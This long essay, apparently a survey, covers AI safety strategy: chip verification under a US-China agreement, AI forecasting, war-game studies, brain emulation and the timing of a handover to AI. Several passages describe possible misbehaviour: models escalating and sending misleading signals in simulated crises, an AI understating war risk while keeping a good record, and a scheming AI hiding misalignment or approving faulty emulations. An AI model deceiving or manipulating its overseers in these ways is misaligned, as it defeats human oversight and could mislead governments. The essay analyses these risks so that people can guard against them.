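Plan A, the agreement between the United States and China that the AI Futures Project recommends, relies on knowing where AI chips are. *Introducing Plan A* says the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is possible because only a few factories make them. They would find existing chips by following sales records and looking for data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. They would then move the chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that each country's auditors could inspect.

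The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. It expects that a country hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build a decisive military AI with them. This is one reason the plan has a deadline.

Smuggling makes the estimate look optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about a third of China's total. Even if auditors found every other chip in China, they would still need to find over 95% of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5% overall. Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than half of the 660,000. However, Plan A assumes that China wants the agreement and opens its sites to inspection, and smuggled chips in a huge data centre are hard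 to hide.

Finding the chips doesn't show what they are being used for. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules for large data centres by using several independent methods. The tools aren't ready yet. In July 2026, *Introducing Plan A* put them one to two years away. In December, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen.

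Plan A would begin by checking that chips run only approved models, and add checks on training later. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting most of the effort into the first check because it is easier. Verifying training is harder, but it would let some training continue, which countries may accept more readily than a total ban on training.

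Other critics doubt that better inspection would be enough. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that outside experts can tell a government what is happening but can't give it the legal power or the competence to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A describes how governments would see all the computing in detail, but not how they would make decisions about it. An honest AI inspector that reported a violation would not solve either problem.

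### Forecasting

Governments can check an AI forecaster's record before they rely on it. The usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of human and AI forecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The institute expected models to catch up around November 2026 if the trend continued, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Models have improved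 a lot since, so these results probably understate what AI forecasters can do now.

A good average score can hide a serious error about a rare event. Suppose the true chance of a war this year is 3% and an AI says 1%. On average this adds only

(0.01 − 0.03)² = 0.0004

to its score on that question. The gap between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 was 50 times as large. An AI that wanted to make a government complacent could therefore understate the risk of war and keep an excellent record.

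Many of the forecasts leaders want can never be checked. If a president asks what would happen under sanctions and under a blockade, and then chooses sanctions, nobody finds out whether the forecast about the blockade was right. Governments can safely use AI forecasts as one opinion among several when the question resembles many that the AI has already answered. They have to trust the AI much more when it compares policies in a situation that has never occurred.

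Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that a trusted AI forecaster with a strong record could also bring rivals' expectations closer together. Two countries that believed the same forecast about an arms race might find it easier to avoid one. Both would have to trust the same AI, just as they would have to trust the same inspector.

### Simulated crises

Advising on war and peace is the hardest of these jobs to check, so researchers have studied it with simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a model run eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now only of historical interest.

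In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing badly, and threats provoked retaliation more often than they produced concessions. The models also sent misleading signals about their plans. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive under a deadline.

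The 95% figure is alarming, but it doesn't estimate what AI would do in a real crisis. Twenty-one games is a small sample, and different rules might have produced a different result. The models could detect that they were playing a game, and people playing war games often take risks they wouldn't take in office. Payne also didn't have people play the same games, so the results don't show whether AI is more aggressive than a human leader. Models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra might also behave differently.

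*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparter and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 100 national security experts with simulated teams of AI players in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The two groups mostly agreed on the broad response. They differed significantly in the particular actions they chose, and in a real crisis one of those actions could decide whether the other side shoots back.

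The effect of the deadline is perhaps the most useful of Payne's findings, because a government could test an AI adviser thoroughly in slow discussions and then use it in an emergency, where it behaves differently. The government could lower the risk by asking several unrelated models to criticise a plan and propose alternatives, without ever asking any of them to choose. This loses little when leaders have days to decide, but if they have only ten minutes they may just take the first option listed.

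### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military has already used AI at a similar speed. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab.

The cause is still in dispute. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was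 used* (The Next Web, June 2026), Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

If outdated intelligence was the main cause, better alignment alone wouldn't have saved the children. An AI aligned to spare civilians could still recommend bombing a school if its records listed the building as a barracks. It might have helped by flagging the records' age, but someone would have needed the time and authority to act on the warning.

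A human decision is also a weaker safeguard when there are so many to make. One team reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams sharing the work would have almost half an hour per target, which is enough to look at a recent photograph. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the Minab target or how long they took, and planners may have chosen it long before the war. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, we can't tell from this case how much of the blame belongs to the AI. Still, the case shows that having a human decide is little assurance unless we know what that person can check.

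### Who would hold the tools

An AI that did all these jobs perfectly could still make the world worse if it helped a small group seize power, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt fear. For example, a general planning a coup has to find allies without revealing the plot to anyone who would report it. An AI that compared people's secret intentions and revealed only the matches would solve that problem.

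An AI treaty inspector could also help a blackmailer. It could confirm that he owns a deadly virus without revealing where he keeps it, which would make his threat as believable as a treaty promise. Requiring both sides to agree to every question would help, since the victim could refuse to take part. But the blackmailer could still use a copy of the inspector that other people trusted.

The AI Futures Project replies that the danger is greater without an agreement. It expects the winner of an unrestrained race to have the world's only superintelligent AIs for some months, which could let a tiny group, or one person, take over. Plan A would make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up, so that nobody has such AIs to themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, similarly rates the risk of permanent bad government as high if the United States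 races for control of AI and medium under an international halt.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that inspections to enforce such an agreement would cover chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them. It compares this with how governments have long regulated ordinary foods, in response to some people's fear that enforcement would take a surveillance state.

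That is a good answer for private citizens but a weaker one for other countries. Plan A would give the US and Chinese governments joint control of nearly all the world's AI chips. Scott Alexander describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who would get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. If the two governments later agreed to stop sharing, an honest inspector would still be right to report that neither was cheating the other.

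## Studies of human enhancement and brain emulation

In most of the proposed jobs, AI would help people as they are now. Another proposal is to have more capable researchers solve alignment, either by making people more intelligent or by running copies of human brains on computers. Early AI could speed up this research, or governments could halt AI development to give scientists time to do it mostly without AI.

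### Why smarter people might succeed

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why they think unenhanced people shouldn't attempt alignment. They don't think the problem is impossible, but they think people are so far from solving it that a researcher who believes he has a solution probably doesn't. They compare this with alchemy. Nuclear physics can turn lead into gold, but alchemists couldn't tell real knowledge of how to do it from an exciting mistake. The alchemists' mistakes didn't wipe out humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone.

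Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves. Such people would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs are not, because such people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

AI has only a small part in Yudkowsky and Soares's plan to have enhanced humans work on alignment. They think carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might help, but they still want to shut down the leading AI companies first, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades and couldn't win a race against those companies. They consider enhancement the most promising of several options, but are very unsure it would work.

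Soares also has a practical argument, summarised in MIRI's strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to resume building more capable AI. He thinks enhancement and emulation are far less risky and that it would be easier to tell whether they had succeeded.

One commenter on the update doubted that people need enhancing at all. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light. Lorentz and Poincaré were brilliant and had many of the ideas behind special relativity, but they never gave up the old picture of space and time. Their failure suggests that recruiting people who think differently might help as much as making researchers smarter.

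Carlsmith sees human enhancement as one of several uses for AI labour. In his essay on paths to safe superintelligence, he calls it a possible "waystation", a milestone that would make the remaining steps easier, and suggests that a narrow "scientist AI" could help people reach it. He would work towards several such milestones at once.

He also doubts that human motives are enough to make enhanced people safe. Power is useful for almost any aim, including ordinary human ones, and people can live with one another partly because no individual can take over. An emulated person who could make thousands of copies of herself might be able to. People also tend to resist being shut down or altered, whereas developers want AI to accept both. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a power grab is a reasonable worry. They would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and have them work in a well-designed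 institution.

### Embryos, adult brains and implants

| Route | Main bottleneck | What AI could speed up | Time before it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Weak genetic predictions, then childhood | Finding which genetic differences matter | More than 20 years |
| Embryo editing | Showing that edits are safe, then childhood | Designing edits and predicting side effects | More than 20 years after a safe method exists |
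| Changes to adult brains | Finding a safe treatment that works | Proposing drugs or gene therapies | Years of trials |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Reaching enough neurons without damaging the brain | Interpreting the signals | Years of trials, with an unclear benefit for research |
| Whole brain emulation | Collecting enough data about living and dead brains | Tracing neurons, fitting models | Decades at the current pace |

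Parents can already pay for a crude form of embryo selection. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus Genomics screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts traits such as height and intelligence. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest would gain only about 7 points over choosing at random. This is far less than Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and the prediction may be wrong. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional organisations have called the companies' promises of smarter and healthier children premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided.

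Editing embryos could in principle change more than selecting them, but it is at an earlier stage. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes a company that is still trying to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. Intelligence depends on many genes with small effects, so raising it would take many more edits than repairing one faulty gene.

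A child born next year from a selected embryo would turn 20 in 2047 and would still have to train as a researcher. AI could improve the genetic predictions, but it can't make the child grow up faster.

Treating adults would avoid that wait. Yudkowsky and Soares say that biotechnology researchers have told them about promising approaches, but don't name one or cite results. An adult's brain has already developed, so a treatment would have to improve it without disrupting what the person knows or cares about. AI could suggest treatments quickly, but doctors would need years to find out whether one slowly damaged a patient's judgement. Carlsmith notes that an enhancement is much less useful if it distorts the person's values.

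Brain-computer interfaces have a more basic limit. Schons (2026) writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that an implanted chip usually records up to about 1,000 neurons at a time, out of some 86 billion in a human brain. Its electrodes also damage the tissue they pass through. AI can help interpret the signals but can't remove that damage. Carlsmith doubts that controlling a device by thought would help researchers much, because difficulty operating devices isn't what limits their thinking.

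### How to emulate a brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation and an emulation. A simulation matches a brain's behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her would remember the event or report that it didn't.

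Building an emulation has three main parts:

1. **Scanning.** Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them in enough detail to show the synapses, the connections between neurons. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, they swell the tissue to about twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections.
2. **Reconstructing the wiring.** Software follows each neuron from image to image, and people correct places where it has broken one neuron in two or joined two together. The finished wiring map is a connectome.
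3. **Simulating activity.** Researchers write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. The wiring doesn't fully determine these responses, so they also need recordings from living brains. To learn and remember, the emulation must also change its own connections as a living brain does.

Recording neural activity is well behind mapping brains. Schons reports that nobody has recorded every neuron in any adult animal's brain. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, researchers have recorded at most half of them for a few minutes. The worm bends so much as it crawls that software loses track of its neurons.

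### From a fly to a person

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes a map of one male fly's brain and nerve cord together. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), that map covers 166,700 neurons. In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model can't form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections.

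Lifelike movement is weak evidence that an emulation is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. The trained network had learned to produce the right movements from biologically meaningless signals. Eon's model could still be right, but its walking isn't enough to establish that.

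Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, gives rough estimates for the first convincing emulations.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by late 2025 | Estimated date | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | Over 100,000 | Whole fly brain | Three to eight years away | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, with checking unfinished | 2030s | About $1 billion |
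| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

He warns that the mouse and human projects could easily cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take 10 more years and the human 20 to 50 more. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human emulation a few decades away, but the estimate is not independent, because one of the institute's scientists worked on the report.

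AI has already made brain mapping cheaper. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that photographing a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that correcting the traced neurons by hand would cost $7–21 billion. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tracing tool, has since cut this manual work about 80-fold. If that held across a whole mouse brain, the correction would cost roughly $90–260 million, about as much as the photographs.

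### Steps that AI can't skip

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) examines how much further AI could speed up brain emulation. Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron checking a sample of human brain. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Advanced AI could probably do all of the checking. But scanning the brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that researchers haven't yet fully developed. More microscopes would shorten the scan, but the chemical preparation would still take several weeks.

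The least certain step is working out how connections between neurons change over hours and days. Scanning destroys the tissue, so researchers can't photograph a synapse, let the brain learn something and photograph the same synapse again. They could experiment on neurons grown in a dish, but each batch takes one to three months to mature, and the cells may behave differently in a living brain.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that, even with superintelligent AI, a human emulation would take about six months if nearly everything went right, and more realistically over a year. The first transformative systems would be less capable than superintelligent AI, so they would probably take longer. Schons similarly doubts that gains at individual steps would multiply across the whole process, because much of it is physical work on tissue and many steps have to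 happen in order.

The first emulations would also be expensive to run. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, largely guessing how the neurons were connected. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed. The 2026 memo estimates that a detailed emulation running at human speed or a few times faster would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $40,000 an hour. Running 100 of them continuously for a year would cost about $35 billion. The same chips could run far more copies of an ordinary AI model, but this matters less if nobody trusts the AI to do the work.

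The memo concludes that emulation is most likely to matter under a worldwide halt to AI development. This fits the order that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, but the halt would have to last. The AI Futures Project thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, which is too soon for a selected embryo to grow up or, by Schons's estimate, for the first human emulation to arrive.

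### Tracing a neuron and judging a mind

An AI needs little alignment to trace neurons, because it needs only the images and experts can check its work by retracing a random sample themselves. The research organisation E11 Bio is also developing protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own combination of colours, so a sudden change of colour would show that a trace had jumped to another cell.

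Even if experts checked the tracing of 3,000 random neurons from a mouse brain and found no serious errors, as many as 70,000 of the brain's 70 million neurons could plausibly be badly traced. Scattered errors may not matter much, because people who lose a lot of brain tissue through injury can often still think and speak. A scheming AI could choose errors that do more harm, but it would need to know what the wiring does, which neuroscientists mostly don't know.

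Judging whether the finished emulation is faithful is much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard tests for this, and long-term behaviour is especially hard to check. If the emulation's learning rules were slightly wrong, the emulated person might seem normal at first and then change as if she had taken a drug for years. According to the 2026 memo, scanning someone could produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". Friends who asked about shared memories could notice gross faults, but they might miss a gradual loss of honesty.

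Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so there may be no original person to compare them with. Nobody would know an emulation's character in advance either, which removes much of the reason for trusting it more than an AI. Soares's hope that success would be easy to recognise is therefore much more reasonable for the wiring map than for the emulated mind.

An AI that assessed emulations would need far more trust than one that traced neurons. If it were scheming, it could approve a faulty emulation or reject a sound one that might have helped people control the AI. It would also have to make value judgements, such as how much change in personality is acceptable.

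### What people would owe an emulation

Current scanning methods require a dead brain, so a volunteer would have to die, and nobody could reverse the death if the emulation failed. An emulated person might be able to suffer, and her operators could copy her, pause her or make her work without any way to leave. They might also want to train a cheaper AI to imitate her, which could mean running her through years of experience just to collect data. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics and consciousness out of their report, so their estimates don't include the time people would need to settle these questions.

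Researchers could reduce the risk by emulating mice and then monkeys first. That would reveal many technical faults, but a monkey can't tell researchers whether it still feels like itself. Carlsmith makes the fair point that using advanced AI for labour raises ethical questions too, but the case for protecting a faithful human emulation is stronger, because it copies a being that people already know can suffer.

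Enhancing embryos raises a different consent problem, since children can't agree to be created for a dangerous research project. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement has ethical drawbacks and weigh them against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone.

### Brain-like AI before a copied person

Researchers could also learn enough from a partly finished emulation to build AI that works somewhat like a brain but doesn't have a human's values. Bostrom has argued that this kind of AI may be less safe than either a faithful emulation or AI designed from scratch.

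Some research already aims to build models of the brain that may not be emulations. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though some people doubt that the plan is feasible or useful. Such a model could match the data without working the way a brain does, just as the diary model matches its author's style without working the way the author's brain does.

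The 2026 memo replies that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. That is a good answer while AI companies are advancing quickly without neuroscience. Under a halt, however, brain research could become one of the easiest remaining ways to advance AI. A treaty that allowed emulation would therefore need rules about which brain models people could build, how large they could be and who could run them.

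## Scenarios and models for dividing the available time

Human brain emulation is probably decades away, but AI agents can already finish some research projects in days. Anyone who wants AI's help preparing for more powerful AI has to decide which jobs to start first. That choice depends on how long AI stays capable enough to help a great deal but too weak to overpower its supervisors.

### The sweet spot

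People can lengthen this period, which Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", by improving the precautions that keep AI from taking over, and AI can help them do it. If they can slow AI development for only a limited time, the sweet spot may be the best time to do it, because earlier they would have only weaker AI to help them, and later they would be working with AIs that could take over. But Carlsmith admits there is reason to doubt that anyone would slow down after racing to that point. An early slowdown could also make a later one easier, because people would already have practice and working institutions.

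The period when AI is capable enough to help but not yet capable enough to disempower people may differ from job to job. In 2024, AI could draft statements that groups accepted even when their members disagreed, but in 2026 it still did worse than experienced researchers at choosing between safety projects.

The sweet spot may never come, or may be too short or too hard to use, and people might not recognise it while they are in it. The AI researcher John Wentworth added that the idea treats capability as a single scale and safety as a matter for one developer. A careful company could be in the sweet spot while a careless rival with an equally capable model was already past it, and everyone's survival depends on both companies.

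### Twelve months by default

Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that once AI automates AI research, it might by default take about 12 months to reach a superintelligence that could easily take over. She considered that far too short and would rather spend 10 or 20 years on the same transition. She thought slow, steady progress would be safer than a complete stop followed by a sudden restart and a jump in capabilities. Society could also choose how much AI labour goes into improving AI, from none to nearly all of it.

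Her plan needs a window of at least six months to a year, and people have to notice it coming. If AI went from useful to superintelligent in days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond. The first automated researchers might also be useful only for improving AI, and might accidentally discover a design for a far more general system before anyone had done any protective work.

Large companies rarely change direction suddenly, so Cotra wanted them to increase safety's share of AI labour steadily as AI improved. Charities and universities might have trouble getting any AI labour, because the leading company could keep its best model to itself or computing could become too expensive for them. Cotra suggested that a foundation could protect itself by owning chips or shares in chipmakers.

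### The case for handing over early

One reader of Greenblatt's essay on deferring to AI turned its reasoning into a rough model in 2026. It imagines a responsible company whose rival is three months from a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. To deal with the danger safely, the company might need advances in machine learning and philosophy that would normally take 25 to 125 years. Dividing that work by the time available gives

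25 years / 3 months = 100

125 years / 3 months = 500

so research has to go 100 to 500 times as fast as usual. AIs might think 50 times as fast as people. Replacing 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 AIs might add another factor of 10 to 20, and working around the clock a factor of 3. Together these give a speed-up of 1,500 to 3,000, which leaves some room for wasted effort.

The speed-up disappears if people have to follow the work, because they would need to read the research, learn the new ideas and argue about them at human speed. The model includes a guess that methods such as debate could allow a tenfold speed-up under supervision. That would produce two and a half years of progress in three months, only a tenth of the smallest workload.

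Under the model, it is therefore better to hand most research and strategy to AIs before people can check the results. Because this offers no protection against a scheming AI, the weakest AIs that can do the job are preferable, a view taken from Greenblatt. They also take less time to train, which leaves more for testing. A company that waits could get stuck, because with less time left it would need more capable AIs to finish the work, and training those would take even more time.

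The estimate of 25 to 125 years is the weakest part of this argument, because nobody has measured how much work is left. If two years of work were enough, people could supervise all of it. The model also treats a disaster after one month as no worse than one after six, although the extra five months might bring a treaty, government action or a rival's failure. It assumes the company is willing to use its lead for safety. The reader who built the model warns that its conclusions depend heavily on numbers nobody knows.

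### Greenblatt's tax

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives a way to think about how much lead time the AIs would need after a handover. They have to do research that makes each new generation more capable, and further research that keeps it trustworthy and wise. He calls the second amount, as a fraction of the first, the "deference-goodness tax". If the same AIs do both kinds of research in turn, then roughly

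extra time = tax × time needed for capability research

For example, if the capability research takes two months and the tax is 50%, the AIs need one extra month. If the tax is 1,000%, which Greenblatt considers possible, they need 20 extra months.

The company doesn't have to start with all of that time. The AIs could gain more time by persuading governments to act, making agreements with rivals or sabotaging hostile projects, as long as they gained it as fast as the tax used it up. They could also reduce the tax by accepting more risk. Greenblatt expects the tax to fall eventually, because research on trustworthiness probably depends more on thinking and less on computing power than capability research does, and thinking will become plentiful, but he allows that the tax might stay high. The AIs might also be unable to tell how much of this research is enough.

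He estimates that a lead of about a month would probably be enough, but that covers only the time after a successful handover. A company that was three months ahead and kept one month in reserve would have two months to train the AIs, test them for scheming and get what it could from supervised research.

Kokotajlo dismisses the idea of solving alignment in three months. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he points out that a capable AI could hide its misalignment until it was too late, so developers can't rely on finding each fault in a test and fixing it. They may also have to stop several times to retrain a model with a different design, adding to the delay each time. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to, because Greenblatt counts his month from when people already have AIs they can trust, while Kokotajlo includes the time it takes to get them.

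### A decade at human level

Plan A would make the window much longer. In its scenario, the United States and China reach their agreement in the late 2020s and begin raising a shared limit on AI capability in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans. *Introducing Plan A* describes about ten years of work at that level but also puts the handover at around 2040, so its timeline leaves closer to five. The pause could last longer if alignment were still unsolved.

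If ten years were available instead of three months, completing 25 to 125 years of work would require research to go only 2.5 to 12.5 times as fast as usual. The early-handover model is based on a guess that people could supervise a tenfold speed-up, so they might be able to check nearly all of the work. By the model's numbers, there is little reason for an early handover when ten years are available.

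The AI Futures Project doesn't want the pause to last much longer than necessary, partly because agreements break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Hidden chips are also a danger, and better technology might eventually let people train dangerous AI on a university's computers. During the pause, the world would still face the risks of nuclear war and engineered diseases without more advanced AI to help.

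A pause that collapses could leave people worse off than before. If the world had 10 or 100 times as much computing power by then, the race would restart at a much higher speed and the next window would be shorter. Kokotajlo therefore wants the countries to agree that, if the deal breaks down, they will destroy the data centres they built after making it.

Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan restricted the wrong things. One expected researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Controlling large data centres would then be useless, so he wanted governments to restrict publication. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter rules if there was enough political support, but feared they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader preferred to let research continue while tightly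 limiting the supply of chips, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

A third objected that the plan left out human enhancement, which would give people a good use for a longer pause. The same author answered that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. He also thought that raising the intelligence of most of the population would take at least 30 years.

### Which jobs to start when

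The time a job takes includes physical work and waiting, which AI may not be able to shorten, and thinking, which it can. If the physical work takes P months, the thinking takes T months and AI does the thinking k times as fast, people can finish the job within a window of W months only if

P + T/k ≤ W

A stockpile of masks might need 6 months of planning and 18 months of manufacturing. An AI that plans 50 times as fast would cut the planning to less than four days, but the job would still take about 18 months. To finish the masks within a three-month window, the factories would have to start work well over a year before the window opened.

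The order also depends on whether people can check the work and whether other jobs rely on it. People can use checkable work while they still distrust the AI, so it can come early. Work they can't check should wait until supervised research has given them better reasons to trust the AI. A job that makes others possible should come before them, so protecting a careful company's models from theft comes before any job that relies on the company keeping its lead.

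| Job | Three-month window | Ten-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles, air filters, treaty inspection equipment | Finish beforehand | Start beforehand, expand during the window |
| Securing AI companies' computers | Mostly beforehand, with AI finding flaws from the first day | Beforehand, then continuously |
| Tests of AI's honesty and judgement | Beforehand | Start beforehand, improve for years |
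| Supervised alignment research | From the first day, for weeks | From the first day, for years |
| New vaccines and medicines | Candidates only, as trials take too long | Trials and production during the window |
| Letting AIs align their successors | After weeks, on thin evidence | Near the end, if at all |
| Treatments to enhance adults | Too late | Possibly during the window |
| Embryo selection, human brain emulation | Too late | Probably too late |
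| Moral authority or final control of weapons | Not at all | After everything else, if at all |

This order is a judgement based on rough lead times. The inspection equipment is a special case because countries need a way to check compliance before they can rely on a long pause. That equipment is perhaps one to two years away, so a government that started work on it only when the window opened would probably never get a ten-year pause.

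Alignment research is near the top in both columns, but it requires more trust in the AI when time is short. With ten years, people can begin with measurable faults, use the results to build better tests, and leave unsupervised research until last. With three months, they may have to choose between doing too little research and accepting research they can't check. A short window therefore raises the minimal target and leaves people less time to find out whether an AI meets it.

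Preparation can make up for some of the missing time. If developers have already built good tests of judgement on unclear problems, they can use the first week to test models instead of arguing about what to measure. Under the early-handover model, it also makes sense to train AI in this kind of judgement in advance, so that a company can get it from a smaller and safer model. Companies may neglect this training because judgement is harder to train than programming and less profitable. Better judgement could also help a misaligned AI make its own plans.

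### What METR found at Anthropic

The best recent evidence about the length of the window is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

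The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also can't fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

In a post about the findings, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, worked out what a doubling would mean for researchers. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If each used to contribute half, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing matter equally,

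speed of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing power)

so software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra arrived at very roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

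If the acceleration keeps feeding on itself, her simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That would put the start of the window close to the present. The record behind it is short and noisy, and new bottlenecks could appear, but even well-informed people had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

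Faster AI progress shortens every window that starts and ends at set levels of capability. Suppose that, at the old pace, models would have taken a year to go from very useful to very dangerous. At twice that pace, they would take six months. If the pace started at twice the old one and kept doubling every six months, they would take about four and a half months.

In 2025, Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when AI began automating much of AI research, and thought the gaps might widen later. A one-month lead would match Greenblatt's estimate of the time the AIs need after a good handover, but it would leave the company no time for the testing and supervised research that should come before the handover. A company that speeds up before its rivals could gain a longer lead.

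METR's evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers. If AI speeds up such tasks much more than it speeds up alignment research that is hard for people to judge, dangerous systems will arrive sooner, but much of the help with alignment will not.

### A threshold that is easy to miss

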